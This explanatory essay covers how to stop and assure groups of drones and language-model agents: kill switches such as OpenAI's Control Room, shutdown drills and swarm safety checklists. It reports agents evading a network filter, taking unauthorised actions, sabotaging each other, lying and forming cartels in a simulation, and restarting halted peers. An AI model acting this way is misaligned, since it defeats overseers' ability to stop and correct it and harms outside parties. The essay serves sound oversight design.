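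An overseer can combine stopping methods, for example by broadcasting a stop signal for speed and using permissions that expire to stop any members the broadcast misses.

### When a drone loses its radio link

Many drones already work on a permission that lapses unless it is renewed. If the signal from the operator's controller disappears for longer than a set time, the autopilot switches to its lost-link behaviour. Depending on the settings, the drone hovers, lands where it is, or climbs to a set height and flies back to its launch point.

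Groups need more planning than single drones. If 100 drones lose contact at the same moment, climb to the same height and fly to the same spot, they will probably collide. Each drone needs its own height or landing place, or a working rule for keeping its distance from the others.

Armed forces that expect jamming may not want drones that return when they lose contact, because an enemy could send a whole swarm home with a radio jammer. If the drones carry on alone instead, their commander can't recall them by cutting off contact, and the jamming that blocks other commands will also block an order to stop. That leaves limits that each drone can check for itself, such as stopping after a fixed time or at the edge of a permitted area. Jamming can also disrupt the satellite navigation that a drone uses to locate the edge. An onboard clock is harder to interfere with, but nobody can shorten the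 time limit after launch.

Language-model agents pose a milder version of this conflict. A company can usually let its research agents stop whenever the permission service fails, but it might not accept that from agents that answer an emergency line. Those agents could instead finish their current calls and take no new ones.

### A stop has to leave a safe state

Operators sometimes have good reason not to stop a group that has gone wrong. On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

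According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the operator set up 500 drones for a show. Shortly before it began, about five weren't accepting their launch data. The crew dealt with this, restarted the whole fleet, and removed two drones that still had problems. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. That rotation puts a drone 100 metres from the centre about 12 metres out of place. The drones rose unevenly, then collided as they moved into their first picture. About 48 seem to have come down, including five that probably fell into the lake.

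Around 450 drones were still in the air. The pilot considered the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of the airborne drones and their flight paths, and decided it was safest to let the show finish. The remaining drones completed it and landed without further incident. This is the pilot's own account, and the good outcome doesn't prove that a pause would have been worse.

A show like this one is centrally scripted, although the NTSB uses the word "swarm". A computer plans every path in advance, and the drones don't react to their neighbours. The paths keep the drones apart only if they all stick to the timetable. Suppose two drones are flying in a line, 5 metres apart, at 3 metres per second. If the one in front receives a pause command two seconds before the one behind, the second drone flies 6 metres further and hits it. A self-organising swarm with a separation rule might cope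 better with an uneven stop, if the rule kept running afterwards.

Even a successful pause is temporary because hovering drains the battery. Cutting the motors is worse, since these drones weighed about a kilogram each and could fall on the crowd nearby. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what "stopped" means at each stage of a flight.

Language-model agents won't fall to the ground when stopped, as drones can, but they can leave work half done. Suppose a purchasing agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it when the stop arrives. Whoever takes over will see an unpaid invoice and may pay it again. A common remedy in software is to record the intended payment first, with a unique number. After a restart, a program can check with the bank whether a payment with that number went through. A stopped agent may also have locked a shared file, which others can't edit until the lock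 is released.

A stop can therefore have two stages. Agents first get, say, 60 seconds to finish or cancel the current step, save their work and release shared files. The infrastructure then cuts them all off, whatever state they are in. If agents are acting outside their permissions, the overseer should skip the first stage, because it would give them a minute to do more damage.

### Everything that has to halt

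In one respect, language-model agents are easier to stop than robots. A robot usually carries its controller on board, while an agent's decisions come from a model that often runs on someone else's servers. Whoever controls those servers can stop the agent without its cooperation.

OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, uses this fact. Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, Control Room gives the job an identification number, which the job sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, the engine refuses its requests.

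OpenAI says that no further output is possible more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop. It attributes the delay to a cache, which temporarily stores earlier approvals so that the system doesn't have to look up every request. In effect, each job has a permission that lapses within 35 seconds. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that if Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request until it works again. OpenAI also searches its infrastructure continuously for engines that someone has started without Control Room. It put the check in the engines because researchers keep rewriting their experiment code, whereas there are only a few kinds of engine to secure.

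The system covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate ways to withdraw models from public use. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own claim, and no independent body has publicly verified it.

Cutting off the model stops new decisions, but the program around the model may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. A full stop has to deal with at least six things:

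| What must halt | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model output | The agents keep making decisions |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Programs that the agents started can keep using their accounts |
| Network access | Agents can reach outside services, including other models |
| Scheduled jobs | Code written before the stop runs after it |
| Shared memory | Other agents, or the same ones after a restart, read the same mistakes |
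| New copies | An automatic system replaces the halted agents |

Credentials matter because an agent can act in many places at once. At a workshop held in May 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), participants noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An access key valid for 24 hours could keep working for most of a day after the stop, unless the services that accept it check for cancellation. Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed* recommends checking an agent's permission at every call instead of once at the start of a session, so that the agent's next call fails once its permission is withdrawn. Cerbos promotes this kind of access control commercially, but the reasoning is sound and matches the principle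 in Control Room.

Network access matters partly because an agent can use it to look for another model. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around the company's network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Control Room could cut off such an agent's own model but could not stop another company's chatbot from answering. In October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a guide to incidents in which agents escape control. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide singles out the risks that agents will copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model where nobody monitors it. An agent that did either could make decisions beyond the reach of the overseer's engines.

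The order of the steps matters too. If the overseer halts the agents first, a program that replaces crashed agents will treat the stop as a crash and start new ones. It makes sense to block new copies first, then cut off model output, credentials and network access, and then cancel scheduled jobs. Investigators will need the shared memory, so people should be able to read it but not change it, and agents should have no access to it.

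### Detecting and deciding take longer than stopping

A stop that works perfectly can still come too late. In the September case, Clubic reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. A human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and OpenAI says this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A 35-second stop would have taken up less than half a percent of that time.

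OpenAI already had a rule that should have made such decisions faster. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets a deadline for people to respond to alerts, in addition to the monitoring system's 30-minute target for raising them. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, either the alert wasn't of this kind or the teams missed the deadline.

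If everyone takes the full time allowed, the alert takes 30 minutes, the decision another 30, and the stop 35 seconds, or about 1% of the total. If the number of affected agents doubles every 10 minutes, it grows eightfold during the decision and by about 4% during the stop. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which would help when a single agent is about to do something irreversible, but halving the time people take to decide would help far more when a problem is spreading through a group.

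The rule's main strength is that uncertainty leads to a pause. To see when that makes sense, let $C$ be the cost of pausing a harmless activity and $H$ the cost of leaving a harmful one running. If the alarm is real with probability $p$, pausing has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If an unnecessary pause costs $20,000 and a missed incident costs $2 million, pausing is worthwhile when there is more than about a 1% chance that the alarm is real. This assumes that stopping is safe, which the pilot at Lake Eola doubted. An overseer who hasn't prepared a safe state has to add the harm done by stopping to the cost of a pause, $C$.

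The model that monitors the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can stop an experiment without waiting for a human if the problem is serious enough, according to Clubic. Automatic stops seem unavoidable for fast problems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. But OpenAI hasn't published how often the monitor has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether its decisions are good.

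A decision rule helps only if someone notices the problem. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a critical TechRadar commentary by an executive of the security company Mitiga, a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Compared with that delay, the difference between stopping in 35 seconds and stopping in an hour is negligible.

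### What a stop cannot undo

A stop prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the July 2026 incident affected Hugging Face and four other services. Halting the agents could not make those companies' systems secure again. The TechRadar commentary counts about 30 disclosed cases between July and October in which agents of four AI companies took unauthorised actions, about half of which reached an outside party. In one case, a security company and 14 other systems had installed a malicious software package. Stopping the agent that published the package wouldn't have removed it from any of them.

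Stopping the agents also doesn't undo their ordinary mistakes. By then, a supplier may have received a mistaken order, a customer may have read the wrong price, and a manager may have based a decision on a false report. The overseer needs a list of everything that left the group, such as payments, emails, published files and changes to other organisations' systems, so that people can cancel or correct each item. If the agents could have altered the logs, the overseer can usually check the list against records kept by the organisations affected.

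Stopping the group leaves the agents' memories and shared files unchanged. If a convention or a false claim caused the trouble, agents that restart with the same memories will probably pick it up again. Wiping all the memories would solve this, but it would also destroy useful work. The overseer can instead restore a version saved before the problem began, if there is one, or remove the false claim and everything that depends on it. Removing the claim this way requires a record of where each claim came from, like the one Xie and colleagues' program keeps.

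### Stopping only part of the group

Halting only the agents involved in a problem avoids interrupting unrelated work, and it can work very well when the agents depend on a hub. If 100 workers communicate only with a manager, halting the manager stops an error from spreading any further through messages. In a group without hubs, an overseer has to halt many more agents. If the spreading number is 1.6, halting a share $f$ of the agents at random reduces it to $1.6(1-f)$, which is below 1 only when $f$ is more than 37.5%.

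Halting a hub helps only until another agent takes over its role, as happened in the July incident when the main coordinator became less active. The agents there also used more than one message board, so an overseer who removes a coordinator or closes a channel should check for a substitute.

A partial stop will often miss some of the affected agents. If it misses a share $m$ of them, and the number affected doubles every $d$ minutes, the problem returns to its earlier size after

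$$d\,\log_2\frac{1}{m}$$

minutes, provided that there are still enough unaffected agents for it to spread to. Suppose the overseer halts 95 of 100 affected agents. If the number doubles every 30 minutes, the remaining 5 will have grown back to 100 in about 130 minutes. If it doubles every 10 minutes, this takes 43 minutes. Finding only half of the affected agents gains the overseer a single doubling time. A partial stop can therefore be a good way to gain time for finding the cause, but the overseer shouldn't treat it as the end of the problem.

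Halted members can also affect those still working, as when half-working robots held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm. A designer who halts part of a swarm should change the halted robots' signals so that the others don't try to stay close to them. Among language-model agents, a manager may see that some workers have gone quiet and reassign their tasks, including the one that caused the trouble, so the overseer should put those tasks on hold too.

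It is sometimes easier to choose which agents to stop by what they are permitted to do than to pick them individually. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused model output in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting for stronger security. It gave priority to safety and alignment work.

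This approach needs only a record of which agents have which permissions, not a list of the harmful agents. It is more disruptive than a precise stop, and OpenAI acknowledges considerable expense and delays to its research from the new security standards. I still expect it to be the better choice whenever the overseer isn't sure which agents are involved, because a harmless agent can resume its work later if it stopped at a safe point, while a harmful one that stays active may do something irreversible. If the logs are complete and cover every channel through which agents can communicate, the overseer can stop just the connected cluster that contains the problem.

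### What official guidance asks for

The guide by NIST, NSA and CISA, published on 16 October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions without instruction and compromise the operator's limits or oversight. It advises operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to build ways to block, contain or terminate those agents quickly.

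The practices include shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The last case applies the principle of lapsing permission to oversight. If a monitor stops reporting, the agents should not continue as normal, because the silence may mean that the monitor has failed rather than that nothing is wrong.

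An error cascade in an ordinary company would probably not count as a control incident. Agents that all rely on an outdated price list may stay within every limit their operator set and still order the wrong goods from hundreds of suppliers. An overseer who stops the group only for officially defined control incidents would miss this, so the trigger should also include harm to the group's own work. The TechRadar commentary criticizes the guide for a different gap. The guide lists four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the machine and the network) but leaves out the accounts and access keys through which a deployed agent acts. The author's company sells security services, but the criticism is consistent with the workshop's finding that isolating one machine may not be enough.

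British cybersecurity agencies issued earlier guidance in spring 2026 with their counterparts in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) summarises it as advising organisations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them rigorously and keep people accountable for them. Gradual introduction also makes stopping easier, since the first group stop then involves, say, 20 agents instead of 20,000.

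Under the October practices, restarting is a separate decision. Operators should preserve as much of the model and its environment as investigators need, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before any agent resumes. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. After the September incident, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Removing the internet access that the model had misused allowed work to continue while the company was still improving its ability to stop the model.

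## Checking the arrangement before relying on it

Limits, monitors and stops can each look sound on paper and still fail in use, so an overseer needs evidence that they work before the group does anything important. Swarm engineers have a checklist for this. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, proposed ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they deploy a swarm in the real world:

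1. Is this an ethical use of a swarm?
2. Does the swarm comply with the relevant laws and regulations?
3. Is there a way to analyse its failures?
4. Can users step in to prevent unwanted behaviour?
5. Can a single robot physically harm people, animals or the environment?
6. Can the swarm's emergent behaviour physically harm them?
7. Can a single robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe?
8. Can a failure of the emergent behaviour make it unsafe?
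9. Can someone hack a single robot?
10. Can someone subvert the behaviour of the whole swarm?

Winfield and colleagues, who adopted the list, class questions 5, 7 and 9 as about the single robot and the other seven as about the swarm. The last six come in pairs because a good answer for one robot doesn't guarantee a good answer for a hundred. Hunt and Hauert imagine 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. One robot is too small to damage a boat, but a hundred in the same spot might. One faulty light would worry a few passers-by, while a fault in the group's behaviour could hide real pollution or shut the harbour needlessly. Hunt and Hauert suggest starting with pollutants that are not dangerous and that a person can easily check.

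### One risk assessment worked through

Winfield and colleagues apply the questions to a fictional swarm of 30 large firefighting aircraft that patrol California for three months. For each hazard they estimate a likelihood and propose a remedy. They estimate a medium risk that aircraft collide, crash or drop their load in the wrong place. They propose a safe fallback, such as circling, for when the swarm behaves unexpectedly, and a recorder for investigators. They would also verify and validate single aircraft under existing regulations before adding more. They estimate a high risk that the swarm puts out a fire somebody lit on purpose, such as a controlled burn or a barbecue, and propose that a firefighter approve each attack.

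The collision check is incomplete by itself, because the number of pairs that could collide rises from zero with one aircraft to 435 with 30. Winfield and colleagues cover this elsewhere in a general plan that requires simulation trials, trials of the real swarm with its operators, and verification of both the robots and the swarm. They also acknowledge that a risk assessment is subjective and may miss risks, and they recommend including people without a technical background.

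### Arguing that a swarm is safe

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-stage process that ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The process is adapted from guidance on machine learning because existing robot standards cover individual robots and not the behaviour that emerges from a swarm. The paper's example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

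The first stage lists hazards for the whole swarm, such as robots blocking an important route. The second turns them into limits that somebody can measure, including limits for a swarm that is partly broken:

| What the engineers measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collisions faster than 0.5 m/s, with no faults | Fewer than 1 a day |
| The same collisions, with faults | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Robots still for over 10 seconds away from the delivery site | Under 10% of the swarm |
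| Rise in stationary robots when 10% of the swarm can't communicate | Under 10% |
| Rise in stationary robots when half the wheel motors fail on 50% of the robots | Under 10% |
| Speed within 3 metres of a guest | Under 0.25 m/s |
| Robots that one trained person monitors | 5 to 20 |

In the third stage, engineers decide what information the robots may use (for example, robots can exchange data only within 5 metres) and how the tests will cover different floors, crowds and faults. In the fourth, they write the rules for the individual robot and test whether the swarm does its job. In the fifth, they compare the swarm with the limits, using whichever method suits each limit. Abeywickrama and colleagues would test broken wheels on real or simulated robots, because the physics is hard to put into equations, but would calculate how long robots stand still from a model of the states a robot can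 be in. In the last stage, engineers move the rules onto real robots and try them in realistic surroundings, with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

The engineers record each stage, including their assumptions about sensors and measurements, their reasons for each design choice, the results of every verification test, and the differences they expect between the tests and real use. Someone who doubts the safety case can therefore trace a claim back to the test that supports it.

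Not all the example limits are usable. One allows fast collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots can't communicate. If a healthy swarm has one such collision every two days, that permits one extra collision in about 2,000 days, and it would take millions of simulated days to distinguish this from chance. The validation was also limited. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square. They did not check the requirement that people carry devices that show the robots where they are, although the speed limits near guests seem to depend on it. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked through the entire process for one swarm. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which builds on the same requirements, adds that the few earlier models of swarms at several levels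 were not checked for accuracy against data from actual simulations.

### The ten questions for 200 purchasing agents

Suppose a company wants 200 language-model agents to buy supplies for its departments. The agents share a file of suppliers and send each other messages, and an ordinary program checks each payment before releasing it. Together, the agents place 4,000 orders a day.

| Question | Evidence that would count as a pass | Can a current method settle it? |
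|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethics | Staff and suppliers have commented on the plan, and a named manager has approved it in writing | No test can, but people can judge it |
| 2. Law | A lawyer has approved the payment rules, and the program catches a large purchase that several agents have split into small ones | Yes, for known rules |
| 3. Analysing failures | An investigator traces a mistake planted in a trial to its source, using records the agents can't edit | Partly |
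| 4. Stepping in | The whole group passes a shutdown drill | Yes, for the conditions in the drill |
| 5. Physical harm, one agent | The program refuses every test order for dangerous goods | Yes, for goods on its list |
| 6. Physical harm, group | When all 200 agents order at once, the program keeps deliveries below what would block a fire exit | Yes, for hazards somebody has thought of |
| 7. Unsafe behaviour, one agent | No serious mistake in 3,000 varied trial orders | **No** |
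| 8. Unsafe behaviour, group | No harmful convention, herding or error cascade in 60 full-sized trials on the real network | **No** |
| 9. Hacking one agent | The agent ignores instructions planted in suppliers' documents, and its login reaches nothing outside its task | **No** |
| 10. Subverting the group | The group still buys the right goods when a few agents pass on false information | **No** |

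The answers to questions 5 and 6 can be firm because an ordinary program prevents the agents from causing the harm. Questions 7 to 10 depend on what a language model will do in situations nobody has tried, so a pass only gives an estimate. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent trial orders, its rate of serious mistakes is probably below one in 1,000. At 4,000 orders a day, that could still mean four serious mistakes daily. If the whole group completes 60 trials with no group failure, such failures probably happen in less than 5% of trials, but a real deployment lasts much longer than a trial.

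Question 3 has a partial answer. Winfield and colleagues want an investigation to establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Good logs establish what happened, but they may not establish why, since an agent's own explanation is weak evidence. The TechRadar commentary recommends treating that explanation as a claim and relying on the logs of the system that received the action, such as the bank's.

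An overseer who gets "no" for four questions out of ten doesn't have to abandon the project. In spring 2026 guidance quoted by the vendor TinyFish, CISA (2026) and its partner agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature, and to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency. In the example, the agents could start with cheap goods that the company can return, and a person could approve anything else.

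### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Most tests that AI developers publish evaluate a single agent. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found only two exceptions in the reports that developers release with their models: some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. He argues that a group of safe agents is often not safe itself. The group may lack a property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has.

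One such property is corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. This could happen if, for example, each purchasing agent halts when told to but also restarts any other agent that stops responding, so that orders aren't late. Each of the 200 agents would pass a stop test on its own, but if a stop order reached them over several seconds, those still running could restart those that had stopped.

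Anderson also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents in a shared codebase slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop and sabotage each other. Each assignment was ordinary, and an agent working alone would have had no other agent to interfere with.

The case for relying on single-agent tests is serious, and Anderson himself supplies much of the evidence. He accepts that testing one agent might in theory bring out the same behaviour as testing a group. If the agents in the July 2026 incident were already inclined to cheat, a good test of one agent could have revealed it. The incident also doesn't show that ordinary safeguards fail in groups, because monitoring was off and the models were less likely to refuse cyberattack requests. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the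 spread of bad behaviour between agents easy to mitigate at present. He also cites Anthropic results in which swarms found about as many software flaws as single agents for the same number of tokens. If groups add so little, developers could reasonably spend their testing budget on the model itself.

The naming-game research also supports this reply. Flint and colleagues predicted what whole groups would do from the recorded choices of single agents. Their simulated groups were built entirely from those individual choices, so in principle one could test an individual agent thoroughly and calculate how the group would behave.

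But the calculation needed the individual's response to every possible history, and then a simulation of the whole group to find out which histories occur. That was feasible with two names and a short memory, but not for agents that read documents and write messages. A tester who doesn't run the group has to guess which situations its members will create for each other. Anderson adds that agents in the July incident used methods other agents had shared, which may have let them succeed at things they couldn't have done alone. He suspects that the favourable results in the study of spread may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate spread realistically.

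Some failures also exist only at the level of the group. For example, several agents might place 20 orders with one supplier that are each acceptable but together exceed the amount above which company policy requires competing bids.

Single-agent tests are therefore the right way to find an inclination to cheat, and they take far fewer resources to repeat. They can't establish that a group is safe, so an overseer with a limited budget should use them to reject unsuitable models early and run full-sized trials only on the models that pass.

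### A shutdown drill for the whole team

Question 4 is the easiest of the ten to test badly, because a person can press a stop button, see a confirmation and check nothing further. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls the proper test a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and are no longer doing anything. The article says the drill must be run while the agents are working as a team, before they get access to any real system.

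Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, outlines a drill for network operators that suits the purchasing agents well. The agents first need a copy of the purchasing system with invented suppliers and no real money, but with the same permissions, schedules and message service as the real one. The testers then prepare work that is hard to stop:

- payments due to go out ten minutes after the stop order
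- tasks that some agents have delegated to helper agents
- an update to a supplier's account that is waiting in a queue
- an agent that has lost its connection

Halfway through the drill, a staff member with the authority to stop the group uses the real control to stop it. That person shouldn't know the time of the drill beforehand, because the drill also tests the decision to stop. The September 2026 incident that NDTV describes involved confusion at this point.

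Someone outside the team that built the system then runs the checks. They use a separate machine to try every key and password the agents held, all of which should fail if access has ended. To check that activity has ended too, they watch the systems on the receiving end, such as the test bank account, the suppliers' inboxes and the login records, until the last scheduled payment is overdue and the longest-lived key should have expired. They also go through the prepared tasks. Each should be either complete and on record or clearly not done, with no payment left in a state where someone might make it twice.

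Ordinary security software may not detect an agent that has survived. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* notes that an agent that pays a vendor twice uses a real login, so the software records an authorised user doing an authorised task. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in the article, only 11% of the 418 respondents reported automatically blocking agents that go beyond their assigned work. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices from NIST and its partners suggest planting canaries, decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. A decoy supplier account would be easy to add to the drill.

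One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop system works. Suppose one agent in 1,000 fails to stop, and each failure is independent of the others. A drill with 200 agents has about an 18% chance of including at least one that fails, and it takes 15 drills to raise the chance to 95%. Fifteen tests of a single agent would have a 1.5% chance. Some drills also have to run under the busiest conditions, because some faults appear only when queues are long. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent results for its own stop system under different operating conditions. For the purchasing agents, the overseer could repeat the drill with the order volume expected at the end of the financial year, with the message service partly down, and at night with whoever is on call.

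The drill fails if any of the following happens:

- an action reaches an outside system after the deadline for the stop
- any key still works
- an agent hasn't confirmed that it has stopped, and nobody can show from other records that it has
- the only proof of the stop comes from the agents or their control screen
- staff can't place urgent orders by hand while the agents are off

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, describes the typical case, in which the main screen acknowledges the order while a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Under its standard, a forgotten scheduled task is as much a failure as a defiant agent, so the overseer doesn't need proof that the agent meant to disobey. The overseer should repair the fault and repeat the whole drill before giving the agents any more permissions.

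The same checks apply when the company retires the agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government bodies to shut down each agent securely and to decommission or repurpose the system's computing resources, including shared ones.

### When the thing under test changes

Swarm assurance depends heavily on fixed rules that an engineer can read. The fifth stage of AERoS verifies a finished set of rules, and the verification log is evidence about those rules only. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave learning robots out of their process. Hunt and Hauert consider simplicity a source of safety because simple robots are less likely to fail in complex ways, and they recommend formally verifying each robot's program where possible. Winfield and colleagues favour a method that evolves robot controllers people can read.

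The purchasing agents offer none of this. The supplier may replace the model with a new version, a manager may reword the instructions, and the agents' memories change every day. Any of these changes can alter the group's behaviour, even if the rest of the system stays the same. In the naming-game tests, the critical mass for the same convention differed so much between successive versions of Llama that a measurement on one was useless for the next.

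A change can also do harm that its makers didn't intend. According to Anderson, Anthropic gave Claude new training partly to make it resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude then began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training from Claude Opus 4.8. A company's purchasing agents running on the affected version could have passed every test the month before the change.

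Some of the evidence stays valid longer than the rest. The first stage of AERoS sets requirements without regard to how the behaviour arises, so a rule such as "no more than $50,000 to one supplier without competing bids" applies to any model. Tests of the payment program and file permissions also remain valid until someone changes the program or the permissions. The results for questions 7 to 10 do expire, along with those from any part of the shutdown drill that relied on the agents' cooperation. The overseer should record the model version, instructions, tools, network and number of agents beside each test result, and treat the result as out of date when any of these changes.

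Daily changes to memory are harder to handle, because nobody can repeat 60 full-sized trials every day. The overseer could clear the agents' memories regularly, so that they never run for longer than the trials did, or rely on monitoring to catch what the trials didn't cover. NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Winfield and colleagues propose a governance board that watches a new swarm closely during a probationary period, supervises it less closely once surprises become rare, and returns to close supervision after a serious incident. For language-model agents, a new model version should also restart the probation.

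Updating a few agents at a time limits the damage from a bad version, but it also temporarily creates a mixed population that nobody has tested. If 20 of the 200 agents get the new model first, 10% of the group may hold to different conventions from the rest. A minority of that size was enough to overturn a settled choice in some of the naming-game groups. The trials before an update should therefore include the mixture as well as each version on its own.
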